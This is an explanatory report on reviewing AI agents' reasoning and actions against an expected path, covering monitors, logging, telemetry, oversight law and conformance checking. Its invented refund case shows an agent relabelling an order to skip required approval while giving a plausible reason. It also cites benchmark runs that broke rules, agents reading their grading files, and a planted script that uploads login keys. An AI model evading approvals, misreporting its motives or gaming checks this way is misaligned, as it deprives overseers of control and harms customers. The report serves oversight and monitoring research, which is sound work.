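# Reviewing where an AI agent's reasoning departs from the expected path, and whether this keeps people in control

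## Comparing what an agent reasoned with what was expected of it

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a code runner or a database. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent keeps looking things up and acting on what it finds until it treats the task as finished. Organisations that run agents can record each agent's reasoning and actions, compare the record with what they expected, and send any departures to a reviewer. This is appealing because agents work too fast for anyone to follow live. It is less clear whether it keeps people in control, since a busy agent also produces far more records than its owners can read.

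A trajectory, also called a trace or transcript, is the full ordered record of one run. It contains the instructions, the reasoning, the tool calls with their results, and the messages. The reasoning is called the chain of thought, and it is text the model writes for itself before it acts or answers. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, compares it to a scratch pad on which the model passes notes to itself. Many providers instead show a shortened version, called a reasoning summary. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that reasoning written in human language gives reviewers a chance to look for an intent to misbehave, but they called the method imperfect and possibly fragile. How far the written reasoning states what drove an action is a question for experiments.

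### A refund that looks correct

In an invented case, an online shop's refund agent is expected to look up the order, check the policy, request a supervisor's approval, issue the refund and notify the customer. The policy waives approval for orders labelled "damaged in transit". A customer requests a refund for a €180 coffee grinder. The agent looks up the order and checks the policy, but instead of requesting approval, it changes the order's label to "damaged in transit". It then issues the refund and notifies her. In its chain of thought, the agent gives the plausible reason that the customer mentioned a dented box, the record should reflect that, and she will get her money sooner.

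Someone who checks only the end result will find nothing wrong. The customer has her money, and the database shows a refund made without approval for a damaged item, which the policy allows. The edit removed the contradiction that would have revealed the problem, so only the trajectory still shows it.

This check is stricter than reading the agent's last message, but the run still passes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the agent's last message from the outcome in its guide to testing agents. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

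Agents often reach the right result in the wrong way, at least in simulations. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 leading models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient to obtain care, for example by ordering a walker from a supplier. As the agent took each action, software checked whether it had permission, whether it had confirmed the facts it relied on, and whether the case prohibited the action. Of 1,974 runs, 921 reached every required outcome, but 254 of those (28%) broke at least one rule on the way. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed, which is similar to the skipped approval in the refund case. Counting broken rules also changes how models compare. Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6% of its runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each did so without breaking a rule in 52.5%.

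Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found that 27–78% of the reported successes of three models involved a hidden violation. They tested the models on τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. This range is less reliable than the 28% because GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three agents under test, whereas fixed code graded the patient cases. The researchers did, however, also review 131 cases by hand.

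These violations show up in the actions, but reading the reasoning as well seems to help a good deal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought works far better than monitoring only actions and final outputs.

### Four sources of an expected path

To call the refund run a departure, a reviewer needs an expected path to compare it with. That path can come from the agent's declared plan, an instruction or rule, a standard procedure, or the pattern of past runs.

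Many agents write a plan before they start. If the refund agent's plan listed an approval request, a reviewer could easily see that the request was missing from the run. But the agent writes the plan itself, and if it had planned to "bring the order record up to date", the run would have matched the plan. People still rely on plans. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

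Instructions and rules come from the people who deploy the agent, so they are more independent of it. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, built AgentPex, a tool that uses an AI model to turn an agent's instructions into checkable rules. For an airline's customer-service agent, it extracted 68 rules about the agent's responses and 36 about the order and combination of steps. It is designed to extract only rules that the text states outright. The shop's policy may well not mention edits to order records, because nobody imagined that an agent would make one. In that case, the most important step in the run breaks no rule. Rules that require judgement can also be left out. The cases in BABA-Bench contain 134 rules of conduct that someone would have to assess by reading the transcript, and Vasudevan and colleagues excluded all of them from the grade.

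A standard procedure, such as the shop's five steps, reveals the missing approval at once, but it describes only one good route when there may be several. Cao and colleagues examined their cases by hand and found that some of the benchmark's task definitions omitted legitimate paths, so an agent could do the job properly and still be counted as a failure. BABA-Bench partly avoids this problem by accepting alternative end states and by checking permission and evidence at each action instead of requiring a fixed sequence of steps.

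Comparing a run with past runs requires no written standard. If one refund in five thousand involves an edit to the order record, that run stands out even though no rule mentions such edits. But the comparison can miss common violations, because an edit the agent makes every day looks normal. At the top of the range that Cao and colleagues report, more than three quarters of the apparent successes contained a violation. A baseline built from those runs would include the violations, and a run with no violations might be flagged as unusual.

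### Four kinds of divergence

A divergence is a difference between the trajectory and the expected path. The term does not imply that the agent was right or wrong, and it covers several things that a reviewer has to distinguish.

| What differs | In the refund run | A case without harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning from instruction | The agent reasons towards a refund without approval, although its instructions require one | The agent considers skipping the approval, rejects the idea and sends the request |
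| Action from stated reasoning | The agent writes that it wants an accurate record, but changes only the label that waives approval and adds no description of the damage | The agent writes that it will search by name and searches by order number |
| Action from procedure | The agent sends no approval request and makes an edit that no step calls for | The agent checks that the payment went through before it notifies the customer |
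| Outcome from intention | The shop wanted a supervisor to look at this refund, and none did | The agent also discovers that the shop charged the customer twice, and reports it |

A gap between an agent's actions and its stated reasoning is the hardest of these to establish, because both come from the agent. Cao and colleagues can check messages to customers more reliably. They compare what the agent claimed to have done with its tool calls, and the prices or dates it gave with the data it had retrieved. Logs don't record motives, so a motive stated in a chain of thought can't be checked this way.

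AgentPex can flag departures of very different importance in the same run, as one of the airline runs that Sharma and colleagues examined shows. A customer with seven reservations suspected duplicates. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found the conflicts and cancelled the two bookings she chose. The benchmark gave the run a perfect score, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. Four of the nine problems it flagged were about tone, including the agent's remark that the itinerary now made more sense. Four were about messages that broke the rules by combining text for the customer with a tool call. The last was that the agent never looked at the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. Sharma and colleagues take that one seriously because tool calls can fail silently, and they seem right to. But the second look was part of a plan that AgentPex had predicted for the task, so the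 agent departed from a model's estimate of good practice. A reviewer would want to know that before calling the omission disobedience.

Some divergences are improvements. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide, describes a flight-booking test in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's view, served the customer better. An airline that had written the policy to protect its revenue might disagree. The refund agent also found a loophole in the wording of a policy. Comparing the agent's reasoning with the expected path gives much the same result in both cases. The cases differ in whether the people who made the rule would accept the outcome, which can't be determined by measuring distance from the path.

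### From a record to a correction

In each review cycle, the shop records every run, compares it with one or more references, and selects the runs that deserve attention, because staff cannot read them all. The comparison can go rule by rule, as in AgentPex, or use a method that expresses the distance between two paths as a number. Much of the selection is done by a monitor, an automated reviewer, usually another AI model, that reads trajectories and flags some of them. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use such monitors. Escalation means passing a flagged run to a more thorough reviewer, and finally to a person.

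The person then checks whether the customer mentioned a dented box, how often the agent has changed this label before, and whether a refund followed each time. Based on the answers, the person may decide that the agent broke the policy, that the difference is harmless, or that the policy needs rewriting. Finally, to correct the problem, the shop can restore the record, take away the agent's permission to edit it, close the gap in the policy, and search earlier refunds for the same edit.

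Reviewers have to compare groups of runs as well as single runs, because some departures are visible only across many runs. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a secretary agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for declining each individual meeting, such as a scheduling conflict or a peripheral topic. Over a week, however, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would reject this pattern if she saw it, but no single refusal would alert her to it.

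All of this is post-hoc review, in which someone examines a step or a run minutes or months after it happened. It differs from approval, where the agent must wait for a person to agree before it acts, and from interruption, where a person or a monitor watches the run and can halt it before the remaining steps. The refund procedure already includes an approval, but the agent went around it, and the shop would find that out through post-hoc review.

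Users who face one approval request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Live supervision requires a person to keep up with dense reasoning, tool calls and changing plans, often faster than she can read. Mitchell and colleagues still hold that someone must assess agents while they run, because neither testing them beforehand nor checking their outputs catches enough problems. Baum and colleagues place less weight on monitoring. They start from Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machinery, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes, and learns for the next time. They argue that the more the machine does by itself, the less anyone can monitor it without losing the benefit of automation, so the supervisor's useful work shifts to planning and teaching beforehand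 and learning afterwards.

Learning afterwards is of limited use when an action can't be reversed. The shop can probably recover €180. But when an agent releases a patient's records to the wrong party, an example of an irreversible action from Vasudevan and colleagues, review can only prevent it from happening again.

### When oversight is meaningful

A company could run the whole cycle and still have little control over its agents. The best-known philosophical account of the difference, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. It starts from the observation that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control. She may influence the wrong part of the process. She may lack information or options, like an operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on. Even with information and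 options, she may lack the capacity to respond well or a realistic idea of what the system can do.

They propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The system should therefore behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error because the photographs of wolves had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

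For the refund agent, the tracking question is whether it would have left the label unchanged if the box had arrived intact. If it would have relabelled any order whose label prevented a quick refund, the dent did not affect its decision, however sensible its written reason sounds. A reviewer cannot tell from one trajectory, and would have to look at similar orders without damage or run the agent again on an altered message.

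The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this fails even when everyone means well. Programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that the commanders are responsible for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same can happen in a shop if its engineers know that the agent can edit order records but assume that supervisors check the refunds, while the supervisors assume that the agent always asks.

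None of this requires the person to be present when the system acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the view that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, and the opposing view that careful planning beforehand is enough. They agree with the second view that control can work at a distance, but doubt that existing military procedures give commanders the understanding that tracing requires. Review after the fact may therefore still be a form of control. Its value depends on what the reviewer can do, and three tests follow.

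The three tests are whether the reviewer can know what the agent did, judge it, and act in time, either to change this outcome or to change the system before the agent does the same again. If she sees only a summary that reads "record updated, refund issued", she cannot know what the agent did. If she has the full trajectory but two minutes per case and no copy of the policy, she will probably accept the story about the dented box. And if she can only leave a comment in a ticket that nobody reads, being able to know and judge is of little use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the purpose at hand determine how much responsiveness is enough, so the tests need an answer for each kind of task.

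### Setting the standard before the run

Baum and colleagues argue that the standard for judging an agent's reasoning has to exist before the agent starts. They distinguish two kinds of reason that a system may track. Proximal reasons, such as a full calendar, bear on a single action. Distal reasons, such as a supervisor's duty to her students, are the broader plans, commitments and norms behind that action. A reviewer can assess single actions by their proximal reasons at any time, but judging a whole trajectory requires distal reasons that were set beforehand in a form the agent can follow. Human subordinates absorb many of these through training and conversation. An agent may not, so someone has to write them down.

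The resulting document, which Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, covers the purposes of the task, the limits of what the agent may do, the considerations that should guide it where no rule applies, and when it must hand over to a person. In the shop, it might require a second reviewer for large refunds, whatever the order record shows. A reviewer who has this requirement in writing is much less likely to be swayed by the agent's explanation, because she doesn't have to decide on the standard while reading a well-written argument for one side.

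The shop might have thought to write the sentence only after the incident. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody foresees everything. They ask for an explicit agenda that people keep revising, and they think its owner discovers commitments she had never put into words mainly by inspecting past runs. The revised agenda then governs the next run. In their view, she still owes an explanation for any harm done in the meantime, even if she could not have foreseen it and deserves no blame.

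Another objection is that agendas, logs and inspection schedules can look like control while changing nothing. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and concede that their framework makes the problem easier to identify but doesn't prevent it. The framework also covers only a single person supervising one or more agents. It leaves out supervision by an institution, which is how the shop and most organisations that run agents at scale operate.

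They require that the person responsible be able to inspect the trajectories in practice. A system that produces a million machine-readable justifications does not meet this requirement if no human can read them, even if every justification is correct. They conclude that the organisation should postpone deploying a high-risk agent if effective oversight depends on such inspection and current technology cannot provide it.

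## The records a review needs and who must keep them

The person responsible can inspect a run only if someone has kept the right records. A divergence is a difference between two things, so a single record can't establish one. If the shop kept only the refund agent's chain of thought, a reviewer could read about the dented box but couldn't tell whether the agent had changed the label. She would need the order database to check that, and the database alone wouldn't show why the label was changed.

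### The layers of a case file

A complete case file would contain the following records.

| Layer | Divergences it helps to establish | What it cannot establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and permissions | Reasoning from instruction; action from procedure | Action from stated reasoning; outcome from intention, if nobody wrote the intention down |
| Declared plan | Reasoning from instruction, if the plan already breaks a rule; action from stated reasoning, if the agent leaves its plan | Action from procedure and outcome from intention, because a plan is written before anything happens |
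| Chain of thought | Reasoning from instruction; action from stated reasoning | Action from procedure; outcome from intention |
| Reasoning summary | The same two as the chain of thought, if the relevant sentence survived the shortening | Action from procedure; outcome from intention; that the agent never had a certain thought |
| Tool calls with results | Action from stated reasoning; action from procedure; part of outcome from intention | Reasoning from instruction; anything that a called program did without reporting it |
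| Memory and messages between agents | Reasoning from instruction and action from procedure, where the cause lies in another agent or an earlier run | Outcome from intention |
| Model version and settings | None directly, but they let a reviewer repeat the run | All four, without a repeat |
| Telemetry | Action from stated reasoning; action from procedure, including what other programs did on the agent's behalf | Reasoning from instruction; outcome from intention |

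The file must contain the instructions that applied on the day. If the shop rewrites its policy after the incident and keeps only the new text, the old run will appear to break a rule that did not exist at the time. Permissions need a separate record, because an agent told not to edit orders may still be able to. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends giving every agent a unique identity and tying it to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The organisation should also record whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. Otherwise, if a refund agent uses a supervisor's login, the database entry will show only the supervisor's name.

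The chain of thought can help a reviewer choose the right correction. Google and several Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and IMDA describes one that helped citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent entered personal details that the application did not need. The testers could see this from its actions, and they learned from its reasoning that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes presumed that it had to pass on everything it had been given. These two mistakes need different instructions to correct them, provided that the written reasoning reflects what drove the agent.

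A reviewer who has only a summary can't draw conclusions from what it leaves out. If the summary of the refund run doesn't mention the approval rule, the agent may have overlooked the rule, or it may have discussed the rule at length in a passage that was cut. The reviewer couldn't tell an oversight from a deliberate evasion.

When several agents share a task, a review also needs records of their memory and the messages between them. Suppose a complaints agent had sent the refund agent a note saying that the box arrived damaged, though the customer had never said so. The refund agent's own run would look much better than it should, and only the message would lead the reviewer to the source of the error. Such records are hard to assemble. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes the problem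 of fragmented logs, where each part of a system keeps its own. It also cites research on why communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. A reviewer may therefore be unsure which of two agents acted first.

To rerun the refund agent on an altered message, the shop needs a record of the model version and settings. If the provider has replaced the model, the shop is testing a different agent. Even with the same version, one repeat is not enough, because an agent may produce different results on the same task. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses this variation as evidence, querying an agent repeatedly at the same point in a task and measuring how consistent its intentions, actions and expected results are. Its method also computes 31 measures from the log, such as repeated actions, loops and errors. None of this requires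 access to the model's internal states, so an organisation that rents its model could do it too.

### What an agent's own log leaves out

The smallest unit in a trajectory is a single action. When an agent runs a script, the trajectory contains the command and what the script printed, but not the files the script opened or the computers it contacted. In *AgentSpy* (October 2026), Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues describe a tool they built to record both from outside the agent's own process.

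AgentSpy starts each run in a fresh virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer. It installs what the task needs before it starts recording, so that the preparation isn't attributed to the agent. It then runs the agent and stops recording before it collects the results. It records the system calls made by the agent and by every program the agent starts. System calls are requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to another computer. AgentSpy then reduces the record to the commands that ran, the files that programs read or wrote, and the other computers they contacted, with a count for each.

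In one test, an agent had to find the invented entries in a bibliography. It ran a short piece of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a register of publications. The trajectory recorded this as one action, during which AgentSpy recorded 35 connections to Crossref. The omission was harmless, but Bühler and colleagues also constructed a case where it would not be. They added an instruction to the agent's guidance to run a script for refreshing a cache. The script uploaded the user's private login keys to an outside server and then performed the expected check. The trajectory shows one command that finished successfully, while the system calls show a program opening the key file and then connecting to the server.

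These examples show that the gap exists, but not how large it usually is. None of the study's four research questions covers what share of activity the trajectories left out. The percentages Bühler and colleagues report are for behaviour that tests of the final result missed. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers inspected AgentSpy's reports on these and flagged 16 (18%) for activity unrelated to the task and 15 (17%) for reaching the result without the guidance supplied. In six of the 88 (7%), all with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent had read the files used to grade it. The researchers judged strictly what was unrelated. The 18% includes a web search during the bibliography task, which many people who wanted their references checked would not mind.

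AgentSpy compares a run with its expected path using two kinds of rules, prohibitions and obligations. A single system call is enough to break a prohibition, such as never reading a private key, so this kind of rule could be used to interrupt a run. Failure to meet an obligation, such as consulting the guidance, is certain only when the run has ended, so checking it has to wait for post-hoc review.

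To find unusual runs, the tool calculates how similar two runs are. For each type of resource *T* (commands, files or hosts), it divides the count for each resource *r* by the total for that type. This gives the proportions *p* for runs *a* and *b*, and the similarity is

sim_T(a, b) = Σ_r min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ_r max(p_a(r), p_b(r)).

The result is 1 if both runs used the same resources in the same proportions and 0 if they had none in common. AgentSpy averages this result over the three types. In 92.2% of comparisons, sets of three runs of the same task scored higher than sets that mixed in another task. This test was fairly easy because the researchers chose the other task to be as different as possible. With GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated runs of the same task had an average similarity of only 0.60, so a lot of variation is normal.

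A rare but serious event also barely changes the score. If one run connects to Crossref 100 times, and another connects to Crossref 99 times and to an unknown server once, their host similarity is still 0.98. The prohibitions are meant to catch that one connection. Bühler and colleagues tested them on one malicious script from each of five types of attack. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and the prohibitions caught 14 of these, with no false alarms in the other 32 runs of the experiment. In all four misses, the script added a hostile address to the settings of the version-control program Git, inside the folder that the agent was allowed to edit, but sent nothing to that address. The 78% recall is a rough figure because the test used only one script per type, with five runs of each.

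An independent check is needed mainly because the trajectory is the agent's account of itself. Bühler and colleagues consider it evidence only to the extent that the agent cooperates. That may be too strong for tool calls, since the software around the model normally logs them and the model can't simply leave one out. But the model can put several steps into a script that is logged as a single call, whether or not it means to hide them.

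Telemetry has gaps too. The refund agent changes a label in an order system that may run on another company's servers. AgentSpy would show a connection to that system, but the change itself would appear in the database's own history, so the shop needs that history as its independent record. Telemetry also doesn't show why an agent did something. When the two researchers could not tell what a run was meant to achieve, they went back to the agent's trajectory.

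### Who holds the reasoning

The records usually belong to several organisations. One company develops the model, another may offer a platform for building agents on it, and the deployer, here the shop, uses the platform to run its agent. The shop has its policy and order database. The platform's provider may have a log of the tool calls, and the model's developer may be the only one with the original chain of thought.

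*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. Ten provide detailed traces of actions with visible chain of thought. Six show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. For many agents sold to businesses, it is unclear from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

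These counts cover what companies had published by 31 December 2025. The researchers tried some demonstrations but did not test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. Some customers may get more than the public documents describe. A "visible" chain of thought may also not be the complete original, and a survey of documentation cannot show whether it is.

Bühler and colleagues note that some providers encrypt the reasoning they return. The deployer then has a record of the agent's actions but not its thoughts, and can't establish whether the agent reasoned its way around an instruction. Almost all the agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so three companies' decisions about what to reveal affect most of the market.

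Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as the joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which can see everything the other contributed. IMDA advises deployers to ask outside suppliers for logs of tool calls and access history. If a supplier can't provide them, the deployer should consider another product, build its own, or give the agent less to do, for instance by keeping it away from sensitive data. A small shop probably can't persuade a large provider to release an agent's reasoning, but it can refuse to let that agent edit order records.

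Outside websites also hold records. If an agent submits a form on a supplier's site, the supplier could confirm it from its logs, if it can tell that the visitor was the agent. Only seven of the 30 developers publish stable identifiers and network addresses for checking this, and six agents present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where they came from.

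### Storage, privacy and protection against alteration

Text takes little space to store. The nearly 700 agent runs behind AgentSpy's comparison of tasks used about 2 billion tokens, the units of text that a model processes. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 8 gigabytes. The stored text would probably be much smaller, because the token count includes the earlier parts of each run that the model reprocesses at every step.

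Telemetry takes more space, since programs make system calls constantly. AgentSpy leaves out the most frequent calls that don't name a file, host or program, partly to keep the logs manageable. Analysis will probably cost more than storage. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that monitoring long agent tasks was especially costly, that adding a person raised the cost further, and that companies may avoid monitoring as a result. The report gives no prices, so the shop can't use it to estimate the cost of a year of reviewable runs. It also cites a prediction that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs to keep an agent's reasoning readable, a trade-off called the "monitorability tax".

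The detail that makes a case file useful for review often puts privacy at risk. The refund file contains the customer's messages and purchases, and the agent's reasoning may add guesses about her honesty. Removing her name doesn't always protect her identity. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could let an outsider identify the user. Privacy law can also prevent a company from sharing logs with the provider or an investigator without consent, which makes it harder to assemble records that several organisations hold. The shop can restrict who reads full trajectories and delete routine ones early, but early deletion means that a later search for the same edit will cover fewer refunds.

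Logs also need protection against alteration. If the refund agent could write to its own log, it could edit the log as it edited the order record. IMDA recommends making logs immutable, so that nobody can delete problematic trajectories. A common technique is to store a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that an entry edited later no longer matches its fingerprint. This reveals tampering but doesn't show that an entry was true or complete when the system wrote it.

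Where the recording happens also matters. AgentSpy's recorder runs inside the same virtual machine as the agent, and a separate program copies the files out at the end. An agent that gained administrator rights could in principle interfere with the recorder or its files before then. Bühler and colleagues assume that the agent software itself is benign and that the danger comes from malicious guidance, so their tests don't cover such interference. If an agent might act against its owner, it would be safer to send each record to another machine as soon as it is made.

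### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed record-keeping duties of the laws considered here. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside this class.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These must include events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, the Act sets a minimum list of what to record, which includes when each use started and ended and who verified the result. It sets no such list for other systems, or for agents as a category.

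Article 19 requires providers to keep these automatic logs, and Article 26 requires deployers to do the same. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. If a pattern takes a year to emerge, the early logs that show it could therefore already be deleted. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the model's developer keeps the chain of thought to itself, the deployer has no log of it to preserve. If another company built the high-risk system on that model, the developer may not count as the system's provider, and so may have no duty under Article 19 to keep the log either.

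Article 14 concerns the people who use the records. It requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust automated output too readily), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties resemble the tests of whether a reviewer can know, judge and act in time. But the Act sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee, and no minimum for how many anomalies that person must catch.

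None of the four articles applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models, which the European articles largely do not cover. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send summaries of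 these risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. To recognise such a case, a developer would seem to need detailed records of what the model did, and probably of its reasoning, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep either. It does require them to keep the full text of any published safety document they redact for five years, but these documents describe policies and assessments rather than individual runs.

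None of these provisions expressly requires anyone to keep an agent's reasoning. A regulator could argue that for some agents the chain of thought is an "event" relevant to identifying risk under Article 12, and a provider could reply that the word covers only inputs, outputs and actions. Until a court or a technical standard settles this, a company can reasonably read the Act as allowing it to keep an agent's tool calls without its chain of thought.

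### What official guidance adds

IMDA's framework goes further than the laws. The current version, 1.5, dates from May 2026 and was updated in June. It recommends monitoring the exchange between user and agent, the tool calls and the model's reasoning, so that an organisation can find the source of a failure. It also recommends logging every step of an agent's workflow and preserving the trajectories of failures. If an organisation can't monitor everything, the framework recommends prioritising high-risk activities, such as updating database records and making payments, both of which the refund agent does. But the framework is voluntary, and IMDA acknowledges that organisations struggle to extract useful information from the volume of logs that agents produce.

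NIST AI 800-4, the report by Rao and colleagues, explains why more precise instructions are hard to find. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It calls best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use "nascent". Participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against, that it was often unclear what to monitor, and that organisations did not know what to do after detecting an anomaly. The report also lists limited visibility into a model's reasoning as a gap. When NIST (2026) released the report in March, it listed open questions including how often to monitor and how to combine automated monitoring with human checks.

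The report is a collection of expert opinion, so the number of times a complaint appears doesn't show how common the problem is. But the report is good evidence that the agency had no proven method to recommend in early 2026. The European duties and Singapore's advice to monitor agents therefore came before any agreed way of testing whether the monitoring works. The texts establish who should keep which records and who should oversee the system, but only empirical evidence can show whether an overseer with those records would notice the refund agent's edit.

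Compliance checks may not settle it either. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argued in August 2026 that ordinary logging checks do not examine what an agent decided. An auditor could confirm that the shop's logs record the label change with the correct time and are protected against alteration, without asking why the agent made the change.

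## How divergence is measured and how many alerts it produces

The shop needs an automated way to compare every run with the expected path. Conformance checking, a method businesses used before AI agents existed, compares a computer system's event log with a model of how the process should go. It is a branch of process mining, which studies business processes through such logs. A typical use of conformance checking is to find out whether every purchase order above a million euros received two checks.

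### Aligning a run with the procedure

*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes three main groups of techniques, which use rules, token replay or alignments. Alignments are the state of the art, according to *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026). An alignment pairs the steps of the recorded run with those of a permitted run. A matching move pairs the same step in both runs. A log move is a step in the recorded run with no match in the permitted run, and a model move is the reverse.

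Matching moves cost nothing, and each unmatched step has a cost, here 1. As *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) notes, a run and a model can have many alignments, perhaps infinitely many, so the software looks for the cheapest. For the refund run, it is this one:

| Recorded run | Expected path | Move | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up the order | Look up the order | Matching | 0 |
| Check the policy | Check the policy | Matching | 0 |
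| – | Request approval | Model only | 1 |
| Change the label | – | Log only | 1 |
| Issue the refund | Issue the refund | Matching | 0 |
| Notify the customer | Notify the customer | Matching | 0 |

The software can convert the cost into a score between 0 and 1, called fitness:

fitness = 1 − (cost of best alignment / cost of worst alignment).

The worst alignment leaves all five recorded steps and all five expected steps unmatched, for a total of 10. The best alignment leaves 2 steps unmatched, which gives a fitness of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

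Suppose that in another run the agent looks up the order, checks the policy, searches a help page, gets the supervisor's approval and issues the refund, but doesn't notify the customer. This run also has one extra step and one missing step, so its fitness is also 0.8, but the shop could fix the omission with a short email. Fitness therefore measures how far a run departs from the procedure, not how serious the departure is.

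The shop could give some steps a higher penalty. If a missing approval counts as 5 and everything else still counts as 1, the worst case rises to 14. The run with the changed label then scores 0.57 and the harmless one 0.86. But this works only because someone decided in advance that approvals matter. Nobody anticipated the label edit, so it still counts the same as searching a help page. A reviewer would learn more from the list of moves than from the score, since the list shows which step is missing and where.

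An unmatched step can also come from a faulty log. If the approval system was down for an hour and recorded nothing, a run with a valid approval would look like a violation. *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (2025) tests alignment methods on a simulated parcel service with both recording errors and real deviations, so each method's explanation can be compared with the true one.

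### Conformance checks on AI agents

*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at the software company SAP that applied conformance checking to four agents running a simulated coffee shop. Eighteen practitioners, mostly consultants, enterprise architects and process managers, used the agents for an hour and produced 371 runs, some with failures the researchers had induced. The check showed that the order agent skipped calculating the total, and that the barista agent skipped estimating the preparation time and then remade an item, which the specification did not call for.

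Some differences were less clearly faults. In a group of similar orders, 13 runs included the time estimate and four did not, but all 17 produced the drink. The practitioners seemed to care about this variation, as 78% named it among the most valuable things the tool showed them, compared with 44% for compliance. Vu and colleagues claim only that the method is feasible, and they did not measure whether it improved anyone's decisions.

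A company can also check rules without specifying a whole path. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, wrote rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

compliance = 1 − (weight of broken rules / weight of all rules).

Seven models each attempted 360 runs across 12 kinds of procedure. Their average compliance ranged from 0.596 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.909 for Qwen3.5-397B. Compliance and correctness often diverged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of its runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of steps. Its compliance was 0.735. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance of 0.874 but gave the right answer in only 43.3% of its runs.

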